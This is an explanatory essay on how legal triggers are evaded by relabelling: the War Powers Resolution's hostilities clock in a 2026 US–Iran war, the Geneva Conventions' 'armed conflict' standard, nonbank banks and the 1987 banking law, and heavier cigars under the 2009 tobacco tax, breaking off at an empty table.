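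Critics replied first that a blockade is an act of war. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), about President Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, the Supreme Court treated the proclamation of a blockade as conclusive evidence that a state of war existed. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has called a blockade a "belligerent act". The Kennedy administration knew the word's significance and called its 1962 naval operation around Cuba a "quarantine". A blockade works because ships' crews expect the navy to fire if they try to pass, so a week without shooting may only mean that the threat is working.

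The incident of 19 April also undercuts the claim that hostilities had ended. The wording of the 1 May letter may still have been literally true, because an "exchange" of fire requires both sides to shoot, and the ship that the destroyer disabled may never have fired back. The legal argument for the boat strikes relies on a similar gap in the 1975 definition. That reading was not available for the clashes on 4 May. Caine instead described them as "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations", but the Resolution has no such threshold.

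Anderson's objection is harder to answer because it does not depend on who shot at whom. The Resolution also covers imminent hostilities, which even the executive branch defined in 1975 as a serious risk from hostile fire. Trump was threatening to resume the war at a moment's notice and had told Congress that the threat from Iran remained significant. Those statements are very hard to reconcile with a claim that the risk had passed.

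Earlier presidents who treated clashes as separate reported each one, but by 8 May the Trump administration had publicly filed no new report on the blockade, the seized ship or Project Freedom. If these were new operations, they probably required new reports. A 2023 law also requires a report on any unauthorised attack or hostilities involving American forces, even defensive ones, that the Resolution does not already cover. If they continued what Trump had reported on 2 March, the hostilities that began in February had not ended.

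The administration had a partial answer for Project Freedom. Hegseth called the operation "separate and distinct" from the February campaign, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that American forces would shoot only if someone shot at them first. This position draws on a 1980 opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel, which suggested that forces on a lawful mission have not been introduced into hostilities if they only defend themselves. *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (Brookings, 2026) summarises a discussion in May at which Finucane argued that this theory fitted neither the law nor the facts. At most, the theory covers the escorts but not a blockade, in which the United States uses force to stop ships.

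Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, and the law professor Oona Hathaway pointed out that the administration had also been inconsistent in arguing that the United States had been in hostilities with Iran since 1979 but was not currently in hostilities. As in the Tanker War, the government combined events when that helped justify force and separated them when Congress's deadline approached.

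### The votes in Congress

Seven Senate resolutions and two in the House to end the war failed before opinion in Congress shifted. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, attributes the shift partly to the war's growing unpopularity and partly to the administration's decision to continue past the deadline. On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 for House Concurrent Resolution 86, which directed the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran. The Senate passed it by 50 to 48 on 23 June (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). It was the first time both chambers had used this power under the 1973 law. Most lawyers have considered the power unconstitutional since *Chadha*, and Trump did not comply with the resolution.

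Anderson argues that the resolution still has legal effects. The executive branch relies heavily on Congress's silence as evidence that Congress accepts presidents' use of force, and an explicit vote against it undermines that claim. The resolution may also matter in court, since the judge in *Crockett* had cited the lack of a resolution that the president had ignored.

Splitting a war into episodes is in one respect easier to challenge in court than relabelling it. To argue that the hostilities had ended, Trump had to concede that they began on 28 February, and presidents usually avoid conceding that hostilities have begun. Bridgeman pointed out at the Brookings discussion that a judge could rely on that concession without defining "hostilities". A plaintiff with standing would first have to bring the case, and the judge would still have to decide whether the hostilities had ended. Bridgeman,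 Finucane and Anderson agreed that service members had the strongest claim to standing.

### The second clock

On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. On 7 July American forces resumed strikes after Trump accused Iran of breaking the agreement by attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The White House treated his letter notifying Congress, dated 10 July, as the start of a new 60-day period, according to Business Today's *Trump Sends Congress Formal Notice As Iran Conflict Resumes* (2026). In the letter Trump described the strikes as "defensive" and "limited" but told Congress that American forces stood ready for further action, Roll Call reported. The same day he declared the ceasefire "OVER". He also reinstated the blockade.

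Hegseth's phrase "pauses or stops" had covered two theories. If a ceasefire pauses the clock, the 36 days between 2 March and 7 April still count, and only 24 remained when the strikes resumed. The administration chose the other theory, that a ceasefire stops the clock for good and the president gets a full 60 days again.

| Effect of the April ceasefire | When the 60 days expired |
|---|---|
| None, because hostilities continued | 1 May |
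| It paused the clock until 7 July | About 31 July |
| It ended the first clock, and a second began in July | About 7 September |

Although three months and a signed agreement separated the two bombing campaigns, the case against a second clock is stronger than the case for one. The United States was fighting the same enemy over the same waterway, and its stated reason for the new strikes was that Iran had broken an agreement made during the ceasefire. The administration had also planned to restart the clock before there was any new fighting to report. If a president can restart the clock this way, the limit applies only to uninterrupted fighting, and a war could go on for years as long as a ceasefire interrupted it every eight weeks.

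Senators of both parties asked the administration in July whether it was using the restarted deadline to get around Congress, according to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026). The second period also ended, and the war continued. The House voted 220 to 204 in September to halt it, its third vote to do so, according to AP's *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). On 24 September the Senate rejected a resolution by 49 to 50, with four Republicans in favour and one Democrat against, as CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026) reported. After Republicans lost heavily in the November elections, Trump acknowledged that the war had contributed but insisted that it would continue, according to Zengerle (2026), in *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?* By early December, more than nine months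 into the war, all three dates in the table had passed, so the administration would need another break in the fighting, or a different argument, to stay within its own reading of the law.

### What reform bills would change

Two bills would rewrite the Resolution. Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced the National Security Powers Act in 2021, and Representative Jim McGovern introduced the National Security Reform and Accountability Act in 2021 and again in 2022. Both would define "hostilities", shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days and automatically bar funding for unauthorised operations that are not defensive.

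The definition would mainly prevent relabelling. The Senate bill's version covers lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, even if it is remote or intermittent. That would include the drone strikes in Libya, the boat strikes and the shots that disabled the Iranian ship in April. The reference to intermittent force would also weaken the claim that a brief lull ends hostilities. A president could still argue that a three-month ceasefire had ended one war and that later strikes began another. To exclude that argument, a law would have to specify how long a break must last before the 60-day clock restarts, or add up all the days of fighting against the same enemy within a year.

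A shorter deadline would make it harder in practice to split a war into episodes, though it would not rule out any kind of reclassification. A 20-day deadline counted from the report of 2 March would have expired on 22 March, when the bombing of Iran was still under way and there was no ceasefire to cite. A president who wanted to continue would have needed a pause every three weeks, which few military campaigns could allow. Small, occasional strikes like those on the militias would fit within the limit as easily as before.

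The funding cut-off addresses a different weakness, the lack of any consequence for a president who passes the deadline. It would take effect without a vote, so Congress would not need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. The Anti-Deficiency Act makes it illegal for officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. A lawyer who concludes that hostilities ended in April would also conclude that the cut-off never applied, so the provision would not directly stop splitting or relabelling. But it would give the officials who approve payments a reason to question that conclusion, because they could face prosecution.

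Both bills would let presidents act alone for a short time against a sudden attack, or against a concrete and immediate threat of one. Just Security expects future presidents to describe offensive operations as defensive to fit this exception, and Trump's July letter already used the word "defensive". The 20-day limit would also apply to defensive operations, so a president would gain less from the label. The House bill would also make it easier for courts to hear such disputes. If that worked, judges rather than the president could decide whether a ceasefire had really ended a war, which would help against every kind of reclassification.

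Neither bill has become law. The participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that a complete overhaul could pass soon. They suggested attaching smaller changes to the annual defence bill, perhaps with a delayed start date so that Republicans would not have to vote against a sitting president of their own party. In July, senators who opposed the war blocked a vote on that defence bill in protest.

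Money is the more immediate pressure. Trump has asked Congress for an extra $67 billion for the war, and the law that funds the government expires on 11 December. Democrats have proposed cutting off money for the war before the new Congress meets in January. They will then control both houses but will still lack the votes to defeat a Senate filibuster or override a veto (Anderson, 2026, *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*), so any limit on the war will probably have to be part of a bill that Trump wants to sign.

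## From "war" to "armed conflict": how the Geneva Conventions took the label away from governments

International law had a version of the "hostilities" problem long before 1973. The main treaties of the 1920s restricted "war", and many lawyers held that a government was at war only if it intended to be. A government could therefore fight on a very large scale and still claim that the treaties did not apply. The diplomats who wrote the replacement treaties in the 1940s chose triggers that depend on what armed forces do.

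### Treaties that applied only to "war"

The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) obliged members to cut off trade with any member that resorted to war in breach of its promises. Its drafters first wrote "the use of armed force" and later changed this to "war". David Hunter Miller, an American legal adviser at the Paris peace conference, considered this only a change in wording. Lauterpacht (1934), in *"Resort to War" and the Interpretation of the Covenant*, doubted that everyone agreed, because the drafters had taken great care to make the change in all the relevant articles.

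By 1927 the League's secretary-general advised that a state of war between two countries "depends upon their intention and not upon the nature of their acts". On this view, even drastic coercion was not war unless the attacker intended a war or the victim treated it as one. Other lawyers, such as Sir John Fischer Williams, thought any resort to armed force was a resort to war.

The *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), usually called the Kellogg-Briand Pact, had the same trigger in its first article, where the parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy. In the second article they promised to settle all disputes peacefully, whether or not the disputes were called "war". The Pact had no penalty for breaking either article.

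In September 1931 Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The American minister to China reported within days that the operation "must fall within any definition of war", according to RealClearHistory's *Japan's Conquest of Manchuria* (2016). Japan called it an "incident". In December it accepted a League of Nations resolution that amounted to a truce, on the understanding that its army could still act against "bandits". It then fought Chinese troops, calling them bandits.

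The word "war" only partly explains why the League took no effective action. Article 10 of the Covenant protected members against external aggression without using the word. Lauterpacht points out that the League's members clearly admitted that Japan had met the conditions for breaching Article 10, and still did nothing. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, also without declaring war, League members found that Italy had resorted to war and imposed limited sanctions. The narrow trigger of "war" mostly helped governments that already preferred not to act.

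### The "China Incident"

Fighting between Japan and China spread after a clash near Beijing in July 1937. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, estimated in a cable to Washington that Japan had at least 150,000 troops in China proper by September. He wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that speeches by Japanese ministers left no doubt that their government recognised a de facto state of war. But Japan officially called the fighting the "China Incident".

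The label deprived Chinese prisoners of what legal protection they had. After the war, the Allies tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo before the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE). In its judgment's chapter on *Conventional War Crimes*, the tribunal found that the Japanese army had refused to treat captured Chinese soldiers as prisoners of war because the government classified the war as an incident. General Akira Mutō, who headed the army's policy bureau from 1939, testified that officials decided in 1938 to keep calling the war an incident and, for that reason, to keep refusing to apply the rules of war. The tribunal also found that Japanese troops killed more than 30,000 Chinese soldiers within 72 hours of their surrender outside Nanjing.

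The label was not to blame for most of this brutality. Japan declared war on the United States and Britain in December 1941 and set up a system for handling prisoners that looked adequate on paper. Yet 27% of the 132,134 American and British troops it captured died in captivity, compared with 4% of those captured by Germany and Italy. The word "incident" gave officers an excuse and deprived their prisoners of a legal argument, but officers without that excuse also treated prisoners terribly.

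### Roosevelt and the Neutrality Acts

The United States also had a law that depended on the word "war". The Neutrality Act of 1935 required the president to proclaim an arms embargo "upon the outbreak or during the progress of war" between foreign states. President Roosevelt applied it to Italy and Ethiopia although neither had declared war. The *"Neutrality Act" of February 29, 1936* replaced the quoted words with "Whenever the President shall find that there exists a state of war", which made the president's finding the trigger. The *Neutrality Act of 1937* kept this wording.

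If Roosevelt had found a state of war in China, the law would have barred arms sales and loans to both sides. He could also have required buyers of other American goods to pay in cash and collect them in their own ships. China depended on American weapons and had few ships, while Japan made most of its own weapons and had a large merchant fleet. Grew advised applying the law, partly to reduce the risk of American involvement, and expected it to have little practical effect on Japan.

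Roosevelt never found that a war existed. On 14 September 1937 he barred government-owned merchant ships from carrying arms to either country and warned other American ships that they would do so at their own risk, according to the official history reproduced in ibiblio's *Japanese Attack on China 1937*. Under the Act, according to Time's *How to be Neutral*, there was no war in China unless Roosevelt proclaimed one. China could therefore keep buying American munitions, and it obtained a $25 million loan from the Export-Import Bank. China could have triggered the Act by declaring war on Japan, but did not do so until December 1941.

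Roosevelt's decision probably helped the victim of the invasion, so it is a poor example of bad faith. Congress in general did not object. But the isolationists had wanted an impartial law, and because the law was triggered by the president's own finding, Roosevelt could choose which side it would favour.

### New triggers in 1945 and 1949

In the United Nations Charter (1945), members promised to refrain from the "threat or use of force" against other states. This restored the idea that the drafters of the League of Nations Covenant had removed in 1919. The International Law Association (2010) concluded that the Charter had left declarations of war with almost no importance in international law.

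The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. Common Article 2, which all four share, applies them to declared war "or any other armed conflict" between states, even if one of the parties does not recognise a state of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, explained in its 1952 commentary that a state could always claim it was "merely engaging in a police action, or acting in legitimate self-defence", and that the new wording made such arguments harder.

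The article refers to a state of war "not recognized by one of them", which, read literally, might not cover a conflict that both governments deny is a war, as Japan and China did for years. The ICRC's *How is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024) closes this gap by treating armed conflict as a question of fact that doesn't depend on a declaration or on recognition by the parties.

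An armed conflict exists between two states when one resorts to armed force against the other. The ICRC requires no minimum duration or number of deaths, and a skirmish can be enough. An attack counts even if nobody shoots back, so the executive branch's argument about "exchanges of fire" under the War Powers Resolution would fail here. Force used by mistake does not count.

The ICRC considers an armed conflict over only after a general close of military operations that is stable enough for people to reasonably discount a return to fighting. Troop movements that prepare for more fighting are evidence that the conflict continues. By this test, the ceasefire of April 2026 almost certainly did not end the conflict between the United States and Iran, given the blockade and the threats to resume bombing. The test makes it hard for a government to divide a war into episodes, because it would have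 to show that each one had ended.

The Conventions also give governments less reason to deny a conflict. Under the Covenant, admitting to war could bring sanctions. The Geneva Conventions apply equally to the attacker and the defender, and a government that admits to an armed conflict accepts duties towards prisoners and civilians without conceding anything about who was right to use force.

Lawyers still dispute how much force between states creates an armed conflict. The International Law Association concluded that the fighting must reach some intensity. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026) accept that the "first shot" reading, under which any force is enough, is dominant, but argue that it produces bad results when one state kills another's military personnel in a third country. The 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq is an example. The disagreement is narrow because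 both tests depend on what happened, not on how a government describes it.

### Conflicts inside one country

Governments were much more reluctant to accept international rules for fighting their own citizens. Droege calls it a major feat that the 1949 conference agreed on any. Common Article 3 forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a proper trial in an "armed conflict not of an international character". The delegates did not define this phrase, and several wanted to exclude riots and banditry.

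The most influential definition came from the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first defendant before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Tadić argued that there had been no armed conflict at the time and place of his alleged crimes. In October 1995 the appeal judges rejected this, holding that an armed conflict exists when states use force against each other, or when "protracted armed violence" breaks out inside a country between the government and organised groups, or between such groups. IRMCT's *Armed conflict*, part of a case-law database run by the tribunal's successor, gives the passage in full.

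Later courts read the definition as requiring an organised armed group and intense violence. Judges look for signs of organisation such as a command structure, a headquarters, control of territory, and the ability to plan operations or negotiate a ceasefire. They assess intensity by the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties, the damage and the number of people who fled. No one sign is essential, and a single attack will almost never be enough.

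A test with so many factors leaves room for argument, as Koh's four factors did over Libya. But Koh's factors mostly measured danger to American forces and the limits of the American mission, which a president can shape. The Tadić factors count violence by all sides, including attacks that meet no return fire. A government cannot lower the total by fighting from a distance, though it can make the total harder to prove by keeping journalists and investigators away.

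The judges also made it harder to split a conflict by place or by enemy. In Tadić they held that the law applies throughout the territory that a party controls, whether or not combat takes place there. In 2017 the tribunal's appeal judges corrected trial judges who had separated Bosnian towns with active fighting from those without it. In some circumstances, the ICRC now adds together the violence of organised groups that fight as a coalition. Fortin (2026), in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, counts the treatment of coalitions among the main changes in the ICRC's 2025 commentary on Common Article 3.

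### Governments that still deny it

No international body has general authority to classify a conflict, so the parties make the first decision about which rules they must follow. The ICRC makes its own assessment, usually tells the parties and often publishes it, but it cannot compel them to agree. Some governments want the label "armed conflict", as the United States does with the drug cartels. Governments that face rebellions more often refuse it, because they want to treat rebels only as criminals.

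France called its war in Algeria from 1954 to 1962 operations to maintain order, and did not legally recognize it as a war until 1999. Russia called its second war in Chechnya, which began in 1999, a counter-terrorist operation. When Ethiopia sent its army into the Tigray region in 2020, the government called it a law enforcement operation. These names did not affect whether Common Article 3 applied, but they made officials less likely to apply it.

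Denying that an armed conflict exists can also leave a government under stricter rules. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered an air attack on a Chechen village in 2000, in which heavy bombs killed civilians who were trying to leave. Russia had not declared martial law or a state of emergency, and had not suspended any of its human rights obligations. The court therefore judged the bombing by ordinary peacetime standards, which restrict killing far more tightly than the law of war, and ruled against Russia.

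National courts have sometimes overruled a government's classification too. In 2002 President George W. Bush decided that Common Article 3 did not protect members of al-Qaeda, because the conflict with them was international in scope. They also lacked the protections that apply in wars between states, because al-Qaeda was not a state. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the Supreme Court held that Article 3 covers any conflict that is not between nations, including the one with al-Qaeda. The Pentagon then told its staff to comply. Congress soon limited detainees' ability to rely on the Conventions in court, which left the Court's classification in place but made it harder to enforce.

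### Russia's "special military operation"

On 24 February 2022 President Vladimir Putin announced a "special military operation" and Russian forces invaded Ukraine. Under Common Article 2, the Conventions applied from the first attack at the latest, whatever Putin called the invasion, so Russia could not use an argument like Japan's in 1937. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Putin for the alleged war crime of deporting Ukrainian children, a charge that presupposes an armed conflict.

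Like the Geneva Conventions, the UN Charter's ban on force applies whether or not a government calls its action a war. Russia's more serious legal argument was therefore Putin's claim of self-defence, which the Charter permits. The UN General Assembly rejected that claim in March 2022 by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly cannot impose binding sanctions. The Security Council can, but Russia has a veto there.

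Relabelling also shifted from the conflict to the people captured in it. In June 2022 a court run by Russian-backed separatists sentenced two Britons and a Moroccan to death as mercenaries, although they had served in Ukraine's armed forces. Russia released them in a prisoner exchange that September. The "mercenary" label served much the same purpose as "bandit" had in Manchuria, but this time the prisoners' governments had a specific rule to cite. The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to treat captives whose status is in doubt as prisoners of war until a competent tribunal decides.

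Compliance has been poor even where the law is clear. The UN human rights office found that Russian captors had tortured or otherwise ill-treated most of the released Ukrainian prisoners it interviewed. The problem was enforcement rather than classification, as it was for Allied prisoners held by Japan after 1941.

The name had much more effect inside Russia. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread "false information" about its armed forces. Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow district councillor who had spoken against the war at a council meeting, was sentenced to seven years in prison that July.

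The name also caused the government some trouble. Parts of Russian military law imposed heavier penalties in "wartime", and during the first months many soldiers who refused to fight faced dismissal instead of prison. In September 2022 parliament created an offence of refusing to take part in combat. It applies in "armed conflict" as well as in wartime and under martial law, so prosecutors did not have to call the operation a war.

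## "Nonbank banks": a two-part definition and its repair in 1987

The Geneva Conventions apply because of what armed forces do, and a government at war cannot easily stop fighting to escape them. Rules triggered by conduct are easier to evade when the conduct is easy to change. From 1970, American law defined a bank as an institution that did two particular things. In the 1980s, companies that wanted to own a bank without the usual legal consequences bought or founded institutions that did only one of them. These became known as "nonbank banks".

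### How the definition came to have two parts

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 regulates companies that control banks. It puts them under the supervision of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and mostly keeps them out of other kinds of business, partly so that banks do not favour their owners' other firms when lending. In the 1980s it also generally stopped them from acquiring a bank in another state unless that state's law allowed it. None of these rules applied to a company whose subsidiary did not meet the Act's definition of a "bank".

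The 1956 definition of "bank" covered any national bank, state bank, savings bank or trust company. It turned out to include industrial banks, a type of consumer lender, if they offered limited checking accounts. The Fed told Congress it saw no policy reason to cover them, so in 1966 Congress limited the term to institutions with deposits that "the depositor has a legal right to withdraw on demand", known as demand deposits. In 1970 it added that a bank must also be in the business of making commercial loans, because a main purpose of the Act was to prevent a few firms from controlling business credit.

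Both amendments corrected a law that covered too much, but together they made it much easier to escape. A firm can escape a definition with two requirements by giving up whichever is easier to lose. If meeting either requirement were enough for the law to apply, the firm would have to give up both, but the law would then also cover institutions that Congress had deliberately left out. AI law faces the same trade-off, since California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers that meet both a revenue test and a compute threshold.

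### Giving up one half

In August 1980 the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who charters national banks, allowed the conglomerate Gulf and Western to buy Fidelity National Bank. Fidelity had disposed of its commercial loans and promised not to make any more. The Fed agreed in March 1981 that Fidelity was therefore not a bank under the Act, so Gulf and Western could keep its other businesses. A California furniture company and the securities firm Dreyfus followed. By 1986 the owners of nonbank banks also included Merrill Lynch and the retailer J.C. Penney, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

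An institution could also avoid the legal definition of a bank by giving up demand deposits, and this became easier over time. Banks had begun to offer negotiable order of withdrawal (NOW) accounts, which let customers write checks. The bank could require notice before a withdrawal, though it seldom did, so customers had no "legal right" to withdraw on demand, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that NOW accounts were not demand deposits. An institution could then offer something very close to checking accounts and make commercial loans without meeting the definition.

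*Information on Nonbank Banks* (1986), a fact sheet from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, shows how quickly other companies tried to use this opportunity. By May 1985 they had filed 441 applications for national nonbank banks. Only 53 of these came before April 1984. The rest followed the Fed's decision in March 1984 to let U.S. Trust, a New York bank holding company, take deposits and make consumer loans through a subsidiary in Florida. Until then, bank holding companies had been reluctant to apply because they expected the Fed to stop them.

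Bank holding companies filed 356 of the 441 applications, although the Fed already supervised them. They mostly wanted to operate in other states. One savings and loan subsidiary, Dimension Financial, planned 31 limited-service banks in 25 states. Commercial firms wanted to take insured deposits without coming under the Act. Some companies told GAO that deposits would replace more expensive borrowing, and nonbanking firms also wanted access to the Fed's cheque-clearing system.

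The number of applications is a better measure of demand than of how many banks were operating. The Comptroller had given preliminary approval to hundreds of applications, but in February 1985 a federal court in Florida ordered a halt to new national charters. Companies could still get state charters, which GAO did not count.

Of the 388 applications filed after March 1984, 58% proposed to give up commercial loans and 42% to give up demand deposits. GAO had expected far fewer companies to choose the second option, and attributed the difference partly to NOW accounts, which had grown in four years from 10% to 26% of the combined total of NOW-type and demand deposits. Two large bank holding companies also told GAO that they chose to give up demand deposits largely because the Fed had adopted a broad definition of commercial loans, which made that half of the bank definition harder to avoid.

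Some holding companies could in effect do both things that defined a bank, by taking deposits in one subsidiary and lending to businesses through another. The Fed tried to prevent this by attaching conditions to its approvals. It forbade holding companies to use a nonbank bank to link deposits with commercial lending, and at first also barred them from giving the nonbank bank administrative support. Several companies said these conditions raised their costs enough that they might withdraw their applications. The Fed could impose the conditions because bank holding companies needed its approval, but it had no similar power over other owners of nonbank banks, such as a furniture company.

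### The Fed's rule and the Supreme Court

In 1984 the Fed tried to close the gap itself by changing its regulations. It redefined demand deposits to include any deposit payable on demand "as a matter of practice", which covered NOW accounts. It redefined commercial loans to include purchases of commercial paper (short-term debt that companies sell to investors) and of certificates of deposit issued by other banks. Some nonbank banks had been using these purchases to supply money to businesses while avoiding ordinary commercial loans.

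The Fed had good policy reasons for its rule. It argued that nonbank banks had an unfair advantage over regulated banks doing the same work, weakened the separation between banking and commerce, and undermined the limits on interstate banking. In *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that there was "much to be said" for regulating institutions that were the functional equivalent of banks, but it unanimously struck down the rule. The Act required that depositors have a "legal right" to withdraw on demand, and a practice of paying on demand did not give them one. The Court added that "the Board has no power to correct flaws that it perceives" in the Act.

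The Fed's earlier positions also weakened its case. Throughout the 1970s it had treated institutions that only bought such instruments as making no commercial loans, and in 1977 it had written that Congress should decide whether "near-banks" ought to count as banks. Other federal agencies disagreed with the Fed too. The Comptroller favoured nonbank banks, and the Department of Justice filed a brief arguing that the Fed's definition was inconsistent with the Act's plain language.

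The Fed also argued that its authority to issue regulations to "prevent evasions" of the Act covered nonbank banks, which matters for any law with an anti-avoidance rule. The Court answered in a footnote that this power let the Fed police conduct within the Act's boundaries but not change them. In 1985 a federal appeals court had taken the opposite view, ruling that the Fed should have used the power to block U.S. Trust's Florida subsidiary. After *Dimension*, the same court upheld the Fed's approval of the subsidiary, and Judge Brown wrote for it that the Supreme Court's decision "squarely rejects" the earlier reasoning.

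On this reading, a power to prevent evasion does not reach a company that has redesigned its business to fall outside the basic definition. To cover such a company, the legislature would have to write the power into the definition or authorise the agency to change the definition. The Court decided *Dimension* under a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but it found the statute clear and so did not defer to the Fed. The Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a federal agency that tried to stretch a statutory definition today would probably have an even harder case.

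When Congress defines a term more specifically, an agency has less room to expand it. The Fed would have had a better chance of regulating nonbank banks under a definition that covered institutions "functionally equivalent" to banks, though such definitions are usually less predictable.

### A trigger that firms did not want to lose

In the *Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987*, Congress redefined a bank as any institution whose deposits the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures. It kept the old two-part test for uninsured institutions, but widened the first part to include deposits a customer can withdraw by cheque. To avoid being defined as a bank, an institution therefore has to do without federal insurance and also give up either cheque-like deposits or commercial lending.

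Deposit insurance is a much better trigger than a depositor's legal right to withdraw on demand. The FDIC decides which banks have it, so companies do not classify themselves, and anyone can check the result. Banks advertise their insurance because it reassures customers. A nonbank bank could drop commercial loans and lose little if its parent lent to businesses elsewhere, but cheap insured deposits were one of the main reasons to own it. By making insurance the trigger, Congress attached the duties to the benefit that companies wanted. Proposals to regulate AI developers by size or research spending have a similar appeal, since a developer cannot easily reduce either and stay competitive.

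The trigger does not cover companies that operate without their own deposit insurance. Many financial technology firms offer accounts or loans through a partner bank, which the authorities supervise as a bank while the firm itself stays outside the Act. Money market funds are uninsured, and customers can usually withdraw their savings at short notice. In 2008 the government temporarily guaranteed the funds anyway to stop a run. A rule tied to a status that firms value is therefore hard to avoid only as long as they have no good substitute for that status.

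Congress let existing owners keep their nonbank banks. A company that controlled one on 5 March 1987, and was not already a bank holding company, did not have to become one. To keep this exemption from becoming a lasting advantage, the Act barred these banks from taking up new activities and, after the first year, limited their asset growth to 7% a year. A company that bought another bank lost the exemption and had 180 days to sell. Any company that had acquired a nonbank bank between 5 March and the Act's passage in August had to comply at once, so companies gained nothing from a last-minute purchase.

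The Act also made many exceptions, including ones for credit unions, some trust companies and credit card banks. One covered a single named company in Kansas City, Missouri, and another covered a savings bank owned by Great Western Financial Corporation. The most consequential exception was for industrial loan companies, much the same lenders whose checking accounts had led to the 1966 amendment.

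### Industrial loan companies since 1987

An industrial loan company is a state-chartered lender that can take insured deposits. Its parent is exempt from the Act if the charter comes from a state, usually Utah, that on 5 March 1987 required deposit insurance for such lenders or was considering a law to do so. In most cases the lender must also have less than $100 million in assets or accept no demand deposits.

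The industrial loan exception preserved part of the old gap because it bars only demand deposits, while the credit card exception also bars any other deposit that a customer can withdraw by cheque. An industrial loan company can therefore still offer NOW accounts to consumers (Goodwin, *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models*, 2026). Congress used the wider phrase elsewhere in the same section, so the difference is unlikely to be an oversight.

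Carmakers and other industrial firms used the exception for years to finance their own sales without attracting much attention. When Walmart applied in 2005, banks and rival retailers objected, and the FDIC delayed applications and imposed a moratorium on new industrial banks with non-financial owners. Walmart withdrew in 2007. Congress imposed a further three-year moratorium in 2010. GAO's *Bank Holding Company Act*, published in 2012, found that exempt institutions other than savings and loans numbered only 57 and held less than 1% of the banking system's assets. The FDIC insured no new industrial bank between 2008 and 2020, then approved two that year and one in 2024.

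Companies now use the exception much more, although its main terms are the same. On 22 January 2026 the FDIC conditionally approved banks for Ford and General Motors. Ford had waited 1,280 days (Lawson and Mangulabnan, 2026). The brokerage firm Edward Jones and the carmaker Stellantis received approval by May, and the consumer lender OneMain announced its own approval in November (PYMNTS, 2026, *OneMain Financial Gets FDIC Approval to Launch a Bank*). That makes at least five approvals in 2026, compared with three in the previous 17 years. Klarna, which offers instalment payments to shoppers, applied in July (Pizzolato, 2026, *Klarna seeks a bank license to directly rival US institutions*), but Nissan withdrew its application in August (Sanneh, 2026, *Nissan pulls ILC application*).

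Another exception from 1987 has come back into use. In September the Comptroller's office conditionally approved a credit card bank for the card issuer Mission Lane, the first in two decades, as Lucy (2026) reported in *OCC approves first CEBA credit card bank in 20 years*. How far these exceptions weaken the Act has depended at least as much on the regulators in office as on their wording.

Congress wrote the exception openly and the new owners need a regulator's permission to use it, so it would be unfair to call them evaders. This requirement also gives the FDIC some of the influence that the Fed lacked over Gulf and Western. Under the FDIC's rules, a parent company outside Fed supervision must agree to examinations, support the bank's capital and hold fewer than half the seats on the bank's board. The FDIC (2026) required the Stellantis bank to keep core capital of at least 15% of its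 assets, three times the level that normally counts as well capitalised. These conditions replace part of the Fed's supervision but do not restrict the parent's other businesses, so the separation of banking from commerce, one of the Act's original aims, does not apply to Ford or General Motors.

In January 2026 Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, reintroduced the *Close the Shadow Banking Loophole Act* (2026). As in 1987, the bill would keep the exception for older banks, in this case industrial banks that the FDIC approved by 23 September 2021, and close it to almost all later ones. Regulators would generally have to block the sale of an exempt bank to a company that the Fed does not supervise. As drafted, the bill would subject the parents of banks approved in 2026, including Ford and General Motors, to Fed supervision and limits on their other businesses. Ford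 and General Motors now have a strong reason to oppose the bill or ask for a later cut-off, and each new approval gives another company the same reason.

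## Tax law: heavier cigars and transactions without substance

Deposit insurance has worked well as a trigger because companies that own banks want to keep it. By contrast, when two similar products are taxed at different rates, sellers of the more heavily taxed one have a strong reason to make it count as the other. Congress created two such differences in 2009, when it raised federal tobacco taxes. The results are unusually easy to measure because officials record how much tobacco leaves American factories and customs warehouses.

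### Cigars that gained weight

The 2009 law, which extended a children's health insurance programme, taxed cigarettes and small cigars at the same rate, $50.33 per thousand, and roll-your-own tobacco at an equivalent rate. Smokers had been using small cigars and roll-your-own tobacco as cheap substitutes for cigarettes. Congress also raised the taxes on large cigars and pipe tobacco, but left many of these products with a much lower tax.

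Only weight separates a small cigar from a large one in the tax code. A thousand small cigars weigh 3 pounds or less, about 1.4 grams each, and anything heavier is large. Small cigars pay a fixed tax per stick, while large cigars pay a percentage of the manufacturer's price, up to a maximum. That percentage was 20.72% before the change and has been 52.75% since. For a cheap cigar that the manufacturer sells at $50 per thousand, the law reversed which category was better:

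| Tax per thousand cigars | As small cigars | As large cigars | Cheaper category |
|---|---|---|---|
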